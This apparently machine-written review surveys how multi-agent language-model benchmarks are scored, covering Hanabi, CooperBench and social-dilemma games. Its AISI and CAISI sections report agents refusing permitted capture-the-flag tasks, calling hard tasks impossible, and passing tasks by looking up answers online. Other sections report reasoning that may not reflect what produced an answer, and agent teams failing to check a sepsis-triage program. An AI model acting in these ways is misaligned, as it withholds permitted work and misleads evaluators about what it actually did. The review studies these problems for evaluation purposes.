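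This training raised the model's Hanabi score from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25. Training it to describe its partner's thoughts in words raised the score to 10.6, and telling it to consider its partner raised it to 9.6. The scores come from 100 deals and are reported without margins of error, so the 0.7-point lead over the version trained to describe thoughts in words could be due to chance.

Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal what the numbers represent, so the researchers stopped Overcooked games at various points and asked the agent 300 multiple-choice questions of each type about its partner. With six options, guessing would be right 16.7 percent of the time.

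| Question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| What does your partner believe you are trying to do? | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| What is your partner trying to do? | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| What will your partner do next? | 55.3% | 64.0% |

Direct questions like these can reveal an improvement that the agent never writes down during play. One weakness is that the researchers got the correct answers to the first two questions by asking the partner, which is also a language model. Because the questions were about Overcooked, the results don't establish that the higher Hanabi score came from understanding partners better.

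### The case for scoring the process

Like a move in Hanabi, a correct answer to a test question can have two explanations. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the accuracy of final answers is insufficient evidence of how a model reached them. Two models can get the same mark for solving a school mathematics problem, though one that has seen only three such problems may have had to reason through it, and one that has seen 10,000 may have followed a familiar pattern.

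They define reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on the results of earlier steps. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. A Hanabi player who sees at once what a hint means would not count as reasoning, even though such quick inferences are much of what interested Bard and colleagues.

Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to score a model's written reasoning for validity and faithfulness. Reasoning is valid if each step is correct and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. Reasoning can have either quality without the other, since a model may accurately report the mistaken argument it used, or write a correct argument that had no effect on its answer.

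For validity, they propose two measures. If *cᵢ* of the *Tᵢ* steps in solution *i* pass a check, the step validity rate (SVR) is the average share of steps that pass, and the verified solution rate (VSR) is the share of solutions in which every step passes. For *N* solutions, these are

$$\text{SVR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{c_i}{T_i}, \qquad \text{VSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}(c_i = T_i)$$

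Suppose a model writes two ten-step solutions, and one contains a single wrong step. The step validity rate is 95 percent, but the verified solution rate is 50 percent, because one wrong step disqualifies the whole solution. If both final answers are right, accuracy is 100 percent. A newer model that no longer makes the wrong step would have the same accuracy but twice the verified solution rate.

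To test faithfulness, evaluators change a step in the model's reasoning that should matter and see whether the answer changes as expected. In Hanabi, they could replace "Ana wants me to play my red card" with "Ana wants me to keep my red card" and let the model continue. If it plays the card anyway, that sentence probably wasn't guiding its decision. LLM-Hanabi includes no such test.

Scores for reasoning can help indicate whether an agent succeeded. In *RACE-Bench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 528 tasks that involved adding a feature to existing software. They compared the agents' stated goals, choice of files and planned steps with a reference based on the change the software's developers had accepted. When an agent's code could be applied but failed the tests, its reasoning covered 35.7 percent less of the reference than when the code passed, and contained 94.1 percent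 more elements that the reference didn't support.

But the reference describes only one accepted way to build each feature. An agent with a better design could lose marks for departing from it, much as Claude Opus 4.5 lost them for rebooking flights. Scoring the reasoning adds a second answer key, which can have the same kinds of errors as the first.

### When written reasoning misleads

The most serious objection to scoring a model's written reasoning is that the reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers shortened a model's reasoning or inserted errors into it without changing the answer. They reply that some tests of faithfulness are too strict because they expect a model to mention everything that influenced it. They argue that evaluators should measure faithfulness and developers should try to improve it, rather than give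 up on written reasoning.

That is a reasonable research programme, but LLM-Hanabi treats the stated reason for a hint as the correct answer when it marks the teammate's interpretation. If the player invented the reason afterwards, a teammate who worked out the real one would lose marks. Game software can check a claim such as "my red card can't be a 5" against the hints and the visible cards, but it can't check a claim about what Ana wanted in the same way.

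When software can't check a claim, a language model usually judges it. Nwadike and colleagues regard such judgments as weaker evidence than a mechanical check. The LLM-Hanabi paper doesn't name its judge or compare the judge's scores with human ones, though it acknowledges that the judge may be biased.

How closely automatic judgements match human ones depends heavily on the question. RACE-Bench used a model to sort software changes into new features, repairs and other types. In a manual check of 100 changes, the model was right more than 99 percent of the time. Judging whether an argument is coherent is much harder. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) cites earlier work in which automatic coherence scores had a correlation of at most 0.453 with human judgements.

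Their own study used a program that looks for contradictions between consecutive sentences of a model's reasoning. They tested seven models on four benchmarks and found no significant correlation between coherence and accuracy. They interpret this as evidence that coherence is a separate quality that accuracy scores miss. The result could also mean that the program measures coherence poorly. Checking only neighbouring sentences would also miss an argument whose conclusion contradicts its first line.

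### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

Transcripts are useful even to evaluators who don't trust the reasoning in them, because they also record what the agent did. They exposed the airline loopholes in τ²-bench, for example. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an attempt to read transcripts systematically. The institute had run nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words.

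Staff first read a sample of failed attempts, then used simple counts and keyword searches to see how common the problems were. One model had refused to do the task in at least 30 percent of its attempts. It often typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These refusals had counted as ordinary failures in the pass rate. Three other models tended to give up on hard tasks, calling them impossible or telling the user what to do instead.

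Some of the reasoning was missing. One model left more than three-quarters of its comments blank, and two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high.

AISI also used GPT-4.1 to search for statements such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided". The search worked better on one message at a time than on whole transcripts, and it cost about £30 to search 90 transcripts for one statement. It didn't cover the models' private reasoning, and staff only spot-checked the results. AISI's later guide, *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, tells evaluators to compare a sample of such results with human labels, and to have several people do the labelling when the question is subjective.

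Transcripts can also reveal when an agent passed a task without solving it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined runs on 40 security tasks and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed three of them by looking up the answers online. OpenAI's o3 had passed one that way.

AISI couldn't tell from its transcripts whether the model that kept refusing would have solved more tasks if it had tried. To find out, AISI would have had to change the prompt or scaffold and rerun the tests.

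## CooperBench: what a team's score says about its members

Hanabi players share one score, so researchers had to question them separately to find out what each one understood. Similarly, if two coding agents build a program together and it fails its tests, the failure doesn't show which agent made the mistake, or whether the problem arose only when their work was combined.

### Two features in one codebase

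*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well coding agents work in pairs. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents start with separate copies of the same code, and each has to add a different feature. Each agent can read only the description of its own feature. The agents can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's files.

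When both agents finish, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair passes only if both sets of tests pass. If the changes conflict, the program tries keeping both versions of the disputed lines, then calls a small language model trained to clean up trivial conflicts.

The researchers chose features that are compatible but affect the same code. They wrote joint solutions that pass all the tests, so every task can be solved. But in 77.3 percent of tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, so most of the difficulty should come from working together.

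### One agent or two

For comparison, the researchers also gave both features to a single agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% |

Khatua and colleagues report that the two leading models had a 25 percent success rate when working in pairs, about half that of a single agent. They call this loss the "curse of coordination".

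A team's score can barely change even when its members are much better at coding. Working alone, MiniMax-M2 passed 95 more tasks than Qwen3-Coder, but in pairs it passed only four more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who replaced Qwen3-Coder with MiniMax-M2 and tested only pairs would have seen no clear improvement.

Dividing a job always makes it somewhat harder, so a pair might do worse even if both members were excellent collaborators. Khatua and colleagues address this in a later version of the paper, presented in October 2026, which reports that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Weak programming can't explain the whole loss, because pairs of the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

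### What the agents told each other

Letting agents message each other made almost no difference to the final scores, though they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Pairs of GPT-5 agents passed 27.9 percent of tasks whether or not they could communicate. The average across all five models was 17.1 percent with messages and 17.6 percent without.

Communication helped the agents avoid conflicting edits. With an ordinary merge and no clean-up, it raised GPT-5's score from 13.9 to 20.4 percent. But after the clean-up steps repaired many of the conflicting attempts, GPT-5 scored the same with or without communication. It is reasonable to repair conflicts so that agents don't fail over matters such as indentation, but the repairs also hide an improvement in how well agents divide up the code.

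Agents were better at agreeing on where to edit than on what to write. In one task, two agents each had to add an option to the same function, which sorts items into groups. One option controlled whether capital letters mattered, and the other reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages with over 3,000 words in total, mostly about line numbers. The second agent reported the wrong default setting for the first agent's option, and neither agent noticed the error.

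The researchers read 50 failed attempts by pairs of agents and assigned each a main cause. In 42 percent, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if that work weren't happening. In 32 percent, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. The other 26 percent were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. These categories account for every failure, and none covers ordinary programming errors, so the figures can't show how often such errors were to blame.

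### Later models and better arrangements

In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, says that social intelligence, rather than coding skill, is the main obstacle to collaboration between agents. Later results suggest that how a team shares its work also matters a great deal. A developer posting as ProKil tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 50 of the tasks in several arrangements and described the tests in *docs* (2026), a report added to the benchmark's code repository.

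| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 26% |
| Lead and helper, without a shared folder | 30% |
| Lead and helper, without a shared task list | 40% |
| One agent | 48% |
| Two agents, sharing code through Git | 56% |
| Lead and helper, with all the aids | 62% |
| Lead and helper, without a formal system for requests | 70% |

The team's score ranged from 26 to 70 percent across arrangements, although every arrangement used the same model, GPT-5.5. When team members could only exchange messages, the arrangement closest to the original one, GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5 had, though the set of tasks and the scaffold were different.

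CooperBench (2026), a report on the benchmark team's site, gives results from one run of 50 tasks for each setup and covers nearly all of those tasks. A single GPT-5.5 agent passed 56 percent, two agents sharing code through Git passed 51 percent, and a lead with a helper passed 61 percent. Because each figure comes from a single run, small differences mean little. The lead typically worked for another two minutes after the helper finished, combining their changes and rerunning tests. Two agents can therefore beat one if one of them is responsible for combining their work.

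ProKil's report also describes a fault that penalized good teamwork. In one run, both agents merged their work and submitted identical files containing both features. The benchmark's merging program couldn't apply the same changes twice, so neither feature passed. Both passed after the program was repaired.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks that included pairs of requests requiring conflicting changes to the same code. On these pairs, one agent given both requests succeeded 62 percent of the time. Two agents unaware of each other succeeded only 16 percent of the time, although each usually passed the tests for its own request. The researchers had kept only tasks in which merging two correct solutions fails, so unaware agents were almost bound to score low. The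 effect of adding a communication channel is more telling, because it recovered only a small part of the loss.

### Why a better member may not raise the score

Suppose two agents' features work by themselves with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, independently of each other. If both features work, the merged program works with probability *m*. Then

$$P(\text{team passes}) = p_1\,p_2\,m$$

The later CooperBench result suggests that *m* is about 0.5 for the best models. If *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₂ = 0.5, the team then passes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 percent, of its tasks. If a new version of the first agent raises *p*₁ to 0.95, the team passes 23.75 percent. A 15-point improvement in that agent therefore adds less than 4 points to the team's score.

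Chance variation can easily hide a gain that small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, evaluators would need to give each version about 70 tasks if they tested the agent alone, and about 1,900 if they tested it in the team. The team could even pass exactly the same tasks as before, if all of the new agent's extra successes fell on tasks where its partner fails.

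When the score does rise, we can't tell why from the score alone. The team would also have reached 23.75 percent if the second agent had improved from 50 to 59 percent, or if a better merging method had raised *m* by the same amount. Pairing two copies of the new agent would make the gain easier to see, because *p*₁ and *p*₂ would both rise. But, as in Overcooked, the score would then depend on how well the agent works with itself.

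The records often don't show whether each agent's feature worked, either. In CooperBench's tests of GPT-5.5 with a lead and a helper, 87 percent of failures happened before any test had run, usually because the combined code wouldn't load. When agents shared code through Git but left a conflict unresolved, the benchmark tested only the first agent's changes, so the pair failed however good the second agent's feature was.

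Transcripts contain more information than a team's score, but tracing a failure through them is difficult. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of research on teams of agents, that one agent's error can spread through later exchanges until its origin is hard to identify. An agent that acts sensibly on a false report from another agent may appear to have caused the failure.

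A simpler check compares the team's result for each feature with that of a single agent. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) counts cases in which a single agent built a working feature but the team broke it. Among 28 pairs of features, this happened seven times when agents worked in parallel and never when they took turns, each starting from the previous agent's code. Some of the seven may be due to chance, because an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time would pass one attempt and fail the next in 21 percent of comparisons even if teamwork did no harm.

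The same project found that later agents often broke features that earlier ones had built, so it had each agent leave a small test for the next one to run. This raised the number of successes from five to eight on 14 pairs of features with many such failures, but the number fell from nine to eight on another 14 pairs without such failures. All the runs used the same model, so the changes in score don't reflect a change in the members' underlying ability.

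### Changing one member at a time

Evaluators can isolate a member's contribution by replacing only that member. Anthropic did this in a search test in which one model coordinated several helpers. With the same helpers, the team scored 85.4 percent under one coordinator and 66.5 percent under another. Apart from chance, the 18.9-point difference comes from the change of coordinator.

This design doesn't identify why one coordinator did better than the other. The better coordinator may have divided the work more sensibly, judged the helpers' reports more accurately, or been able to answer more of the questions without help. Running both coordinators without helpers would show how much of the difference remains.

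The result also applies to only one set of helpers. A coordinator might work better with some helpers than others, as Claude Opus 4.5 worked better with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. Repeating the comparison with different helpers would test this. If the helpers nearly always failed, even a much better coordinator might add little, just as a better programmer adds little to a pair whose other member fails.

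### Testing members without a team

Another design tests each model alone with questions about working with others, so no partner, message channel or merging program can affect the scores. In *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 41 models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. They used four ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general or scientific knowledge, two benchmarks about other people's beliefs and emotions, and 198 questions about four coordination games.

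Hu and colleagues conclude that improving a model's individual abilities doesn't reliably produce the abilities it needs to interact with other agents. Between the first and third generations of Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), average accuracy rose from 23 to 64 percent on the ordinary benchmarks, but only from 44 to 55 percent on beliefs and emotions.

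The paper reports a positive correlation between individual and coordination scores but doesn't give a coefficient. Calculated from the averages for all 41 models, it is about 0.83. The correlation between the ordinary benchmarks and the questions about beliefs and emotions is about 0.88. Both correlations are strong, so a gain on ordinary tests is decent indirect evidence of a gain in these skills, but individual models can fall far from the trend.

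| Model | Ordinary benchmarks | Coordination questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.6% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.9% | 53.7% |

The first two models score almost the same on the ordinary benchmarks but differ by 15 points on coordination. Qwen3-8B scores slightly higher than the smaller Qwen3-4B on the ordinary benchmarks but much lower on coordination. Among the 13 models that average over 60 percent on the ordinary benchmarks, coordination scores range from 32.5 to 53.7 percent.

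The paper's title is an overstatement. Coordination scores do rise with individual ability. Smaller gains in percentage points don't prove that a skill is improving more slowly, because the tests differ in difficulty. Developers also train models heavily on mathematics and programming. The models answered questions about games instead of playing them, so a high score doesn't show that a model would read its partner's messages in time or keep its promises.

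### Agents that check less in a team

A model may also behave differently when it works in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The study tested five Anthropic models, and each team consisted of copies of a single model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and exceeding the budget. To catch enough cases among the 100 test patients, the program would have to treat at least 27 patients with sepsis at $4,000 each, which alone averages $1,080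 across all 100.

Teams caught a smaller share of cases than single agents did. The gap was largest, at about 59 percentage points, for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two.

A language model read the transcripts to check whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was failing to detect sick patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams of nine did all three less often than single agents, even though a team has more members who could do them. Programmers tended to keep to their assigned parts. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use when bystanders each leave it to others to help.

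Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams' programs. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and attempted fixes, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't assign the three behaviours at random. The model reading the transcripts also had each program's results, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each positive label with a quotation.

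The researchers then changed how the teams worked. Group chats and reviews of each other's code didn't reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system usually helped, most reliably when the manager also wrote a safety specification. With these changes, teams were about as cautious as single agents, so the models had been able to act more cautiously all along.

Tests of single agents would not have predicted these gaps, and one team's result would have been a poor predictor of another's. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's teams did only 3 points worse than its single agents, the smallest gap of the five models, though its gap on the sepsis task had been the largest.

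## Social dilemmas: when better reasoning does not raise the cooperation rate

The players in Overcooked, Hanabi and CooperBench share a goal. In a social dilemma, each player gains by not cooperating, but all of them do worse if nobody cooperates than if everybody does. Researchers who test language models in social dilemmas often report a cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a model cooperates. When a model gets better at reasoning, this rate may rise, fall or stay the same, because cooperating is sometimes a good decision and sometimes a bad one.

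### Two standard games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two players who want only points for themselves will therefore both defect in a single round and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

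The public goods game is a similar problem for a group. Each of *N* players starts with *e* tokens and puts some of them, *cᵢ*, into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor *α* and the players share it equally, so player *i* ends up with

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

The factor is larger than 1 but smaller than *N*, so a token in the fund is worth more than one token to the group but less than one to the player who contributed it. With four players, 100 tokens each and a factor of 2, everyone ends with 200 tokens if all contribute everything and with 100 if nobody contributes. If only one player contributes nothing, that free rider ends with 250 tokens and the three contributors with 150 each.

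A player who understands the game perfectly may defect in a single round because they want points. Another may cooperate because they misread the rules, or because they understood them and gave weight to the other players' points. Both reasons for cooperating produce the same cooperation rate.

### When cooperation pays

If the players may meet again, they can punish each other for defecting. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *δ* of another one. Both players use a strategy known as grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. With the payoffs above, a player who always cooperates expects to earn

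$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

A player who defects now earns 5 in this round and 1 in every later round:

$$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperating is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* gives

$$3 \ge 5(1-\delta) + \delta = 5 - 4\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

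The threat of permanent retaliation therefore sustains cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half. No milder threat can sustain it at a lower chance, because permanent defection is the harshest punishment in the game. If the chance is 0.3, cooperating is worth 4.3 points and defecting 5.4. If it is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 points and defecting 9.

Above one half, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. A player whose partner always defects should still defect.

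### Two agents with the same cooperation rate

Suppose evaluators test two agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and tell them the chance of another round, which is 0.3 in half the games and 0.8 in the other half. The evaluators count how often each agent cooperates on its first move. One agent cooperates only when the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation, and the other flips a coin.

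| Agent | Chance 0.3 | Chance 0.8 | Overall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100 points |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A developer could turn the coin flipper into the strategic agent without changing the overall cooperation rate. The difference between the cooperation rates in the two conditions completely distinguishes the two agents.

Counting every move instead of just the first would cause another problem, because longer games would carry more weight. Games last five rounds on average when the chance of another round is 0.8 and 1.4 rounds when it is 0.3. With a cooperative partner, the strategic agent would cooperate in 78 percent of its moves, because it cooperates in the longer games.

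Even a large difference doesn't prove that an agent worked out the threshold, since the agent might be following a rule of thumb such as "cooperate in long games". Evaluators could check by raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4, which lowers the threshold to one quarter. An agent that calculates should now cooperate when the chance of another round is 0.3, but one that follows the rule of thumb will still defect.

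Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten simple programs, using the same four payoffs, and told the models the probability that a match would end after each round. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
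|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini and GPT-4o-mini cooperated at almost the same rate in the longest games. Below the threshold, Gemini nearly stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated at its highest rate. Their average scores in the short games were also close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move, so neither those scores nor the cooperation rates from long games would have revealed the difference.

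Each tournament ran only once, and the two models did not face the same mix of opponents, because successful players multiplied between phases and unsuccessful ones died out. In the short games, GPT-4o-mini was gone by the third of five phases, so its cooperation rate comes from the first two, when more opponents were cooperative. But even if Gemini had made all its cooperative moves in those two phases, it would have cooperated in only about 17 percent of its moves there.

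Some studies also include games with a known last round. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both players should defect in it. The same logic then applies to the round before, and so on back to the start. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares such games with ones that end at random. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) also gives both kinds the same expected length, so that any difference comes from the prospect of future rounds rather than the number played.

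### Reasoning models that cooperated less

The best-known results on reasoning and cooperation come from games in which nobody told the models how likely another round was. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a single round of the public goods game described above, with four players and 100 points each. It contributed in 96 percent of 100 trials. When they made it write out 15 steps of reasoning before deciding, it contributed in 33 percent. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered the rate by 58 percent.

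They then compared four ordinary models with reasoning versions from the same companies, again with 100 trials per game. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

| Models (ordinary → reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | Public goods, contributed | Dictator game, share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
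| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

Every reasoning version cooperated less, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning. Claude changed least, and it was the only case in which the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model. In the other pairs, the two versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

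Finally, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups kept contributing, while all-o1 groups contributed about 20 percent of the time. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less often and o1 more often, and in groups with two of each the overall rate settled below 50 percent. The more copies of o1 a group had, the less it earned in total.

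Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. These totals appear to be the cooperation rate expressed in points. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so 40 decisions can add at most 4,000, and the two totals are 98 and 19 percent of that. If the totals had included the points players started each round with, GPT-4o's would be about 1.7 times o1's instead of five times.

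*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens and could contribute to a shared fund that grew by a factor of 1.6. Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups. In one, members could spend tokens from a separate allowance of 20 to reward or punish each other. A reward cost one token and gave the other player one, while a punishment cost one and took away three. Including the allowance, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

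| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

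The five reasoning setups at the bottom all contributed less than the four ordinary models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

Within o3-mini, though, contributions rose with reasoning effort while earnings fell. At high effort, it earned less than agents that contributed nothing and punished nobody. The likely reason is punishment, since each punishment costs the two players a total of four tokens, and the ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 at low effort to 0.88 at high effort. GPT-4o earned the most of any model despite contributing less than the other three ordinary models, so contributions are a poor guide even to how well a group does. The high-effort and o1-preview results come from one run each, and the others from five.

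Model size doesn't affect contributions consistently either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 models reasoned more deeply about strategy and contributed less in the last round of a public goods game. The two smallest models contributed everything they had, and the largest contributed nothing. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the larger model contributed more.

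### Better strategy, narrower aims or wording

One explanation for the drop is that reasoning models play better. Defecting earns more points in a single round, and a model that works through the payoffs is more likely to notice this. Results from a harmony game, where cooperating is best for each player individually as well as for the group, support this explanation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that three reasoning models cooperated every time in such a game, while non-reasoning models did not. If reasoning only made models more selfish or suspicious, it shouldn't have helped them cooperate there.

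The second explanation is that reasoning changes what a model tries to achieve. The dictator game is good evidence for this because the partner can't respond, so there is no strategy to work out. GPT-4o presumably understood that giving points away would leave it with fewer, yet all four reasoning versions gave less. They may have assumed, without being told, that the only purpose of the exercise was to earn points.

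Good reasoning about other players doesn't guarantee good results if a model's aims are narrow. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested models separately on predicting other players' next moves and on playing the games. In a coin-collecting game based on a social dilemma, OpenAI's o3 predicted 59 percent of moves correctly, while InternVL3-78B, an open model, predicted only 37 percent. But o3 earned slightly less than a player moving at random, and InternVL3 earned slightly more, apparently because it cooperated more readily. Telling o3 to be selfish or cooperative changed its behaviour a great deal. One model, UI-TARS-1.5, did have the highest scores for both prediction and earnings.

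The third explanation is the wording of the prompts. Li and Shirado tell the model that future interaction "is uncertain". The payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma are 300, 200, 100 and 0, which again puts the threshold at one half. The word "uncertain" doesn't establish which side of the threshold the game is on, so the model's choice may depend on how it interprets the phrase.

Small changes in what a model reads can change how it plays. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models often calculated the payoffs for a single turn and defected, even in repeated games. Wording that stressed the long run kept a reasoning model's cooperation high with generous partners, but had little effect on an ordinary model. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), reasoning lowered Llama-3.3-70B's reward in a public goods game from 1.50 to 1.01 when the model couldn't see earlier rounds. When it could see even one, the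 reward was 1.50 with or without reasoning. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their prompt as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected.

Evaluators could separate the three explanations by telling a model to earn as many points as possible for itself, with its reasoning switched on and then off. If reasoning had improved the model's strategy, a gap in cooperation rates should remain, because the model would still cooperate by mistake without reasoning. If reasoning had narrowed the model's aims, the gap should close, because the model now has the same aim in both conditions. If wording was responsible, the gap should change when evaluators describe the same payoffs in other words.

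*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did part of this by telling six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In single rounds, Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected with or without reasoning, and so did the other recent models. The lack of a difference between reasoning and non-reasoning fits the idea of narrower aims, but these models are newer than Li and Shirado's, and *CoopEval* didn't test them without that instruction.

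GPT-4o cooperated 95 percent of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, but about half the time in most of Tewolde and colleagues' games. Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its own points, which may explain the lower rate. But they also asked it to reason in writing, which had reduced its cooperation in the earlier study even without being told to maximise its points. Some of its remaining cooperation was clearly poor play, because it sometimes identified the action that was best for it and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

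Given the same selfish instruction, the six models cooperated much more when the rules made cooperation worthwhile. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, they averaged 0.07 in single rounds, 0.59 when there was a 0.8 chance of another round with the same partner, and 0.80 when they could agree on binding payments to each other. A low cooperation rate in single rounds is therefore weak evidence that a model can't cooperate.

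Changing the chance of another round to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The threshold for cooperation to be worthwhile is again one half. The original chance and both alternatives are above it, so the result doesn't show whether the models would notice when cooperation stopped being worthwhile.

### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

The prompt in these games tells a model exactly what each choice is worth, whereas in ordinary dealings an agent has to work out what cooperation would involve and whether its partners are willing. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested agents' ability to do this. The contest used Concordia, software in which language models play characters in a written story and another program decides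 the results of their actions.

The contest had five settings, in which characters haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, played games on a reality show or negotiated an alliance between two villages. The 25 teams could practise on public versions, but the organisers judged their agents on 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent had to fit in with a majority that had its own habits. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the agent formed the majority, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when outsiders joined them. The organisers also tested the best agents with each other in cross-play.

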